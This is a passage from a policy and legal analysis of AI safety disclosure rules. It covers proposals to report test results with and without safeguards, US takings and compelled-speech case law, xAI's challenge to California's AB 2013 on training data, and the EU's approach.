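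These norms would be voluntary, and journals have less power over AI firms than over drug companies. Navaie recognises that the first laboratory to adopt the norms might be at a disadvantage. The norms would have more force if governments or large customers refused to rely on safety claims that didn't meet them.

### Test results with and without safeguards

Another proposal is that firms should test each model before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. Suppose two models each give dangerous instructions in 1% of tests with their safeguards on. Without safeguards, the first does so in 2% of tests and the second in 40%. The finished products look equally safe, but if somebody stole their weights or found a way around their safeguards, the second would be far more dangerous.

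Current laws don't clearly require both figures, since a firm can summarise its risk assessment without giving either. Many firms already run tests without safeguards, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym, so publishing those results would often cost them little money. Doing so wouldn't reveal how they built the model. But thieves could use the results to identify the model most worth stealing, and a frightening figure might mislead people who will only use the version with safeguards. A firm could give the exact result to a regulator and publish a rough range.

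### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published figures about its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company offered the figures as a basis for common limits. It had previously kept secret how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.

Unlike most of the disclosures above, this one concerns how a firm builds its models. It gives outsiders no direct evidence of danger, but firms and governments can't agree to limit something that nobody measures. The disadvantage to the firm depends on how detailed the disclosure is, because Google's objection about combining figures applies here. Rivals could read public figures without publishing their own. A regulator could instead collect the same figures from every firm in confidence and check them, which would be fairer to the first firm that volunteers.

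A threshold that counted only pretraining would also be easy to get around, because a firm could shift computing power to later stages of training. SB 53 avoids this by counting those stages too.

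## How far may a government go in forcing disclosure?

The AI laws passed so far leave most research private. A state or federal government that wanted to require more disclosure would face two limits in the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and a trade secret can be property. The First Amendment requires it to have a good enough reason to make anyone speak, including a company.

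### Trade secrets as property

Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without registering it with the federal government. To register a pesticide, the manufacturer submits its formula and studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto sued to stop the EPA from releasing the company's data, arguing that publication would destroy its trade secrets and so amount to taking its property.

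In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them that way. But whether publishing Monsanto's data was a taking depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and Congress had changed the rules twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could publication require compensation? |
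|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No, because the government had promised nothing |
| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After 1978 | The EPA could publish all health, safety and environmental data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

The Court reasoned that after 1978, if Monsanto valued secrecy more than the right to sell a pesticide in the United States, it could sell the product only abroad. The Court allowed publication even of the data from 1972 to 1978, leaving Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards.

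Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), where a federal appeals court ruled against Massachusetts. The state had ordered them to report each brand's added ingredients, by relative amount, and planned to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court thought the law was poorly designed to protect health, and that its speculative benefits did not justify the companies' huge loss if their secrets became public. It also held that Massachusetts had offered the companies nothing substantial in return, and could not make them give up their secrets just to keep selling a legal product.

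The two courts disagreed about whether permission to sell something counts as a benefit. The Supreme Court treated Monsanto's registration as a benefit, but the appeals court didn't treat access to the Massachusetts cigarette market as one. The distinction is not very convincing, since Monsanto's pesticides were also legal products that it couldn't sell without complying.

A better explanation is that the companies had to reveal different things. The 1978 pesticide law let the EPA publish safety studies but kept manufacturing processes secret. The Massachusetts law would have revealed something close to a recipe that a competitor could copy. Tobacco companies also had more reason to expect secrecy, because other governments either didn't publish the ingredients of particular brands or promised to keep them confidential.

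*Reilly* is a fairly weak precedent. The three judges who decided it split three ways, according to Holland & Knight (2004), and the ruling binds courts only in a few north-eastern states and Puerto Rico. But it went further than *Monsanto* in one respect, because the judges blocked the law instead of making the state pay.

Since 2018 Oregon has required drug companies to report their costs, their profits and the reasons for large price rises. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. Koh and Bea (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, disagreed about whether the law violated free speech, but both judges followed *Monsanto* in rejecting the industry's claim that every release of a secret would be a taking. Oregon's trade secret law had contained a similar exception for decades, so companies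 could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

The exception has had little practical effect so far. By May 2020 drug companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and Oregon had not published any of them by the time of the ruling.

These cases suggest that AI firms' property rights are strongest for methods they developed before a disclosure law existed. Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that makes firms publish how they train their models. A firm could argue that it paid for its 2025 training method expecting to keep it secret. That argument would be weaker for a method it developed in 2028, but the firm could still cite *Reilly*, since the state would be demanding the method itself and offering only permission to sell in return. A law that required only test results would be closer to the pesticide law.

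The Supreme Court may soon change these rules. The drug industry's trade group has asked it to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets (PhRMA (2026)). On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's view of the case. A lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation writes that the Court eventually hears roughly 70–75% of the cases in which it makes such a request (Morgan (2026)). AI has a much shorter history of regulation than medicine, so AI firms might keep a stronger claim to secrecy even if the drug companies lose.

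### Three tests for compelled speech

When a company challenges a disclosure law under the First Amendment, the result often depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards of review.

| Standard | When courts use it | What the government must show | How disclosure laws usually fare |
|---|---|---|---|
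| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what someone says, and the speech isn't commercial | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to serve it | They rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | They can survive |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | Most survive |

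Suppose a state makes AI firms publish how often their models give dangerous instructions in tests. Under *Zauderer*, the state would mainly have to show that the figure is factual, could help the public and is easy to report. Under *Central Hudson*, it would also have to explain why it didn't require less disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, the law would probably fail if the state could have tested the models itself.

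The two more lenient standards come from disputes over advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose the possible costs, since he had little interest in withholding a fact that clients needed.

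Judges disagree about how much compelled speech *Zauderer* covers, and some would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements. They also disagree about what "uncontroversial" means. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in centres that discourage abortion, because abortion is controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines. But it has since blocked mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

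Scientists disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A state would therefore have trouble defending a law requiring firms to warn that a model might cause one, but it could more easily defend requiring them to report test results.

### Facts and opinions

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws that required companies to write reports. One law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the companies would have to take positions on politically charged questions in the state's terms. But it suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

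The other law required online businesses to assess and report how their products might harm children. The court objected that the businesses would have to give opinions about which content was harmful and help the state suppress it. It applied strict scrutiny even though the reports would go to the government in confidence.

The same court upheld Oregon's drug-price law under *Central Hudson*. The industry objected most to having to explain why prices had risen. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, answered that a company's reasons for a past decision are historical facts. Oregon had said it would accept an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Judge Bea disagreed, arguing that explaining a pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech and that this part of the law should fail strict scrutiny.

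On 9 November 2026 the court made a similar distinction between two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report three groups of greenhouse gas emissions: those from their own sources (Scope 1), those from the electricity and heat they buy (Scope 2) and those by others, such as suppliers and customers (Scope 3). SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

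A divided Ninth Circuit panel let California enforce its rules on reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The majority saw these figures as facts about a company's own operations that investors could use, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It also credited studies finding that such reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It applied *Central Hudson* without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough.

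The court found that requiring the risk reports probably violates the First Amendment, so California can't enforce the requirement while the case continues. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their business plans. The judges saw this as forcing companies to express opinions on a contested political subject.

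The Scope 3 reporting requirement also failed in court. A company often has to estimate its suppliers' emissions from industry averages, and the court thought the results were too inaccurate and too remote from investors' decisions. A court therefore won't necessarily treat a claim as a simple fact just because it is expressed in numbers.

These rulings are preliminary. A lower court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, the court could block the other emissions reporting requirements too.

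### xAI and California's training data law

The first major test of these rules for AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026 this law has made developers post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build any generative AI system available in the state. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, lists the main things it must cover:

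- the general sources and characteristics of the data
- how the datasets relate to the system's purpose
- their approximate size, which can be a range
- whether they include copyrighted or licensed material
- whether they include personal or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

The law applies to systems released since January 2022, more than two and a half years before California passed it. It doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be or set its own penalty, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it under the state's unfair competition law.

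xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. The company argued that the law was too vague, compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. It said the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

xAI's property claim depends on how much detail California requires. A full list of datasets might help a competitor, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will have to explain why a similar summary would reveal its own secrets. Its best argument is that it built some of its models before the law existed, but that helps only if the summary reveals something valuable.

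On speech, xAI argued that California was partly trying to expose bias in AI systems, which would make the disclosures politically controversial. It also wanted the courts to limit *Zauderer* to advertising or speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj points out that limiting it this way would threaten many other disclosure rules, including those on finance, health and the environment.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they would help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected the argument about bias because it relied on testimony from one of the law's supporters, not on the law's text or anything a legislator said.

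California's victory was narrow. Bernal said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to use *Zauderer* because the dispute had little to do with misleading advertisements. He applied *Central Hudson* instead, and decided it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he warned xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

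xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied that information to help consumers choose between AI models is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At a hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Even if xAI loses the appeal, it can return to the lower court with more evidence.

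AB 2013 is unusual because it concerns how firms build their models. California has avoided much of the conflict with trade secrecy by requiring firms to disclose very little. If the law required enough detail for an artist to find out whether a firm had trained on a particular drawing, both of xAI's main claims would be stronger.

### What could an AI law require?

No court has decided whether a state can make an AI firm report its risk research. The table compares possible duties with the closest Ninth Circuit cases, and the last column is a prediction.

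| What the firm would have to report | Closest comparison | Chance of surviving a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents involving its own models | Scope 1 emissions | Good |
| Results of tests it has run | Scope 1 emissions | Good |
| Its existing safety policies | Existing moderation policies | Fairly good |
| Why it released a model despite a bad test result | Reasons for drug price rises | Fairly good, unless the Supreme Court changes the rules |
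| Harm that other companies cause with its models | Scope 3 emissions | Poor, unless the firm already has the data |
| How likely its models are to cause a disaster | Climate risk reports | Poor |

Lawmakers can often ask for facts instead of opinions. A state could ask which tests a firm ran, what it found and what evidence its managers considered before they approved a release. The answers would tell the public more than a vague statement that the firm considers its model "acceptably safe", and the requirement would be easier to defend in court.

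The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require contain both facts and opinions. A firm that considers such disasters science fiction could object that these laws make it discuss risks in the state's terms. California could answer that the laws mostly require a firm to report its own assessment, and that nobody disputes that killing more than 50 people would be bad. By contrast, people disagree about what counts as hate speech. But they also disagreed about future climate risks, which helped companies win their case against having to disclose them.

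It is less clear whether courts would treat reports on unreleased models as commercial speech. Customers can't buy a model that only a firm's own staff use, so California couldn't argue that they need the reports to compare products. It could argue that investors need the information, which is part of the reason the climate panel accepted the emissions reports. That argument would be stronger for an incident that might lead to lawsuits than for a minor failure in testing.

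### Reporting in confidence

Having to report to a regulator usually burdens speech less than having to publish a statement. Koh and Bea discuss two other appeals courts that were lenient toward requirements to report to tax and securities officials. In 1988 the Supreme Court also suggested that a state could publish fundraisers' financial reports itself instead of making them read out the figures when they asked for donations. A state might therefore face less legal risk if it had AI firms file their test results with an agency and the agency posted them.

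But keeping reports confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem. The reports on risks to children were confidential, and the Ninth Circuit still blocked the law. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately report their largest donors to the state. California had rarely used the information in its investigations and had accidentally put many of the forms online. That case was about freedom of association, which AI test results don't usually involve, but it shows why a regulator should collect only information that it will use and can keep confidential.

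Confidential reporting also avoids most of the property problem, because a secret shared only with a regulator can still be valuable. But *Monsanto* shows that if a state promises to keep firms' reports secret and later decides that the public needs to see them, it may have to pay for any trade secrets it reveals. It can avoid this by stating from the start that it may publish evidence of serious danger.

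Orders not to publish raise the opposite problem, because they stop people from speaking. The US government once used such secrecy orders against cryptographers.

### Europe

European companies can also claim rights to property and free expression, and EU courts check whether a restriction on those rights is proportionate. But EU law has no close equivalent of the three American standards, and it more explicitly allows compulsory disclosure.

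The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive mainly protects companies from people who steal or leak their secrets. It doesn't override EU or national laws that require companies to disclose information to the public or the authorities in the public interest. It also protects people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, such as journalists, and those who expose wrongdoing to protect the public. Employees can share a secret with their representatives if the representatives need it to do their job.

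Under the AI Act, officials may request only the information they strictly need to assess risks and enforce the law. They must keep that information confidential, including source code, subject to the exceptions in the EU Trade Secrets Directive, and protect it against hackers. The Act also requires developers to use a standard template for the public summary of training data, so they have less room than under California's AB 2013 to argue that they don't know how much detail to give.

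EU courts have been fairly willing to let the public see evidence about safety. In 2019 the EU's General Court overturned a food safety agency's refusal to release studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The next year the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release a report on a drug trial. The manufacturer had argued that the whole report was confidential, but the court expected it to show how releasing particular passages would harm its business. The courts have not yet decided whether AI firms must do the same for the risk reports they give the AI Office.
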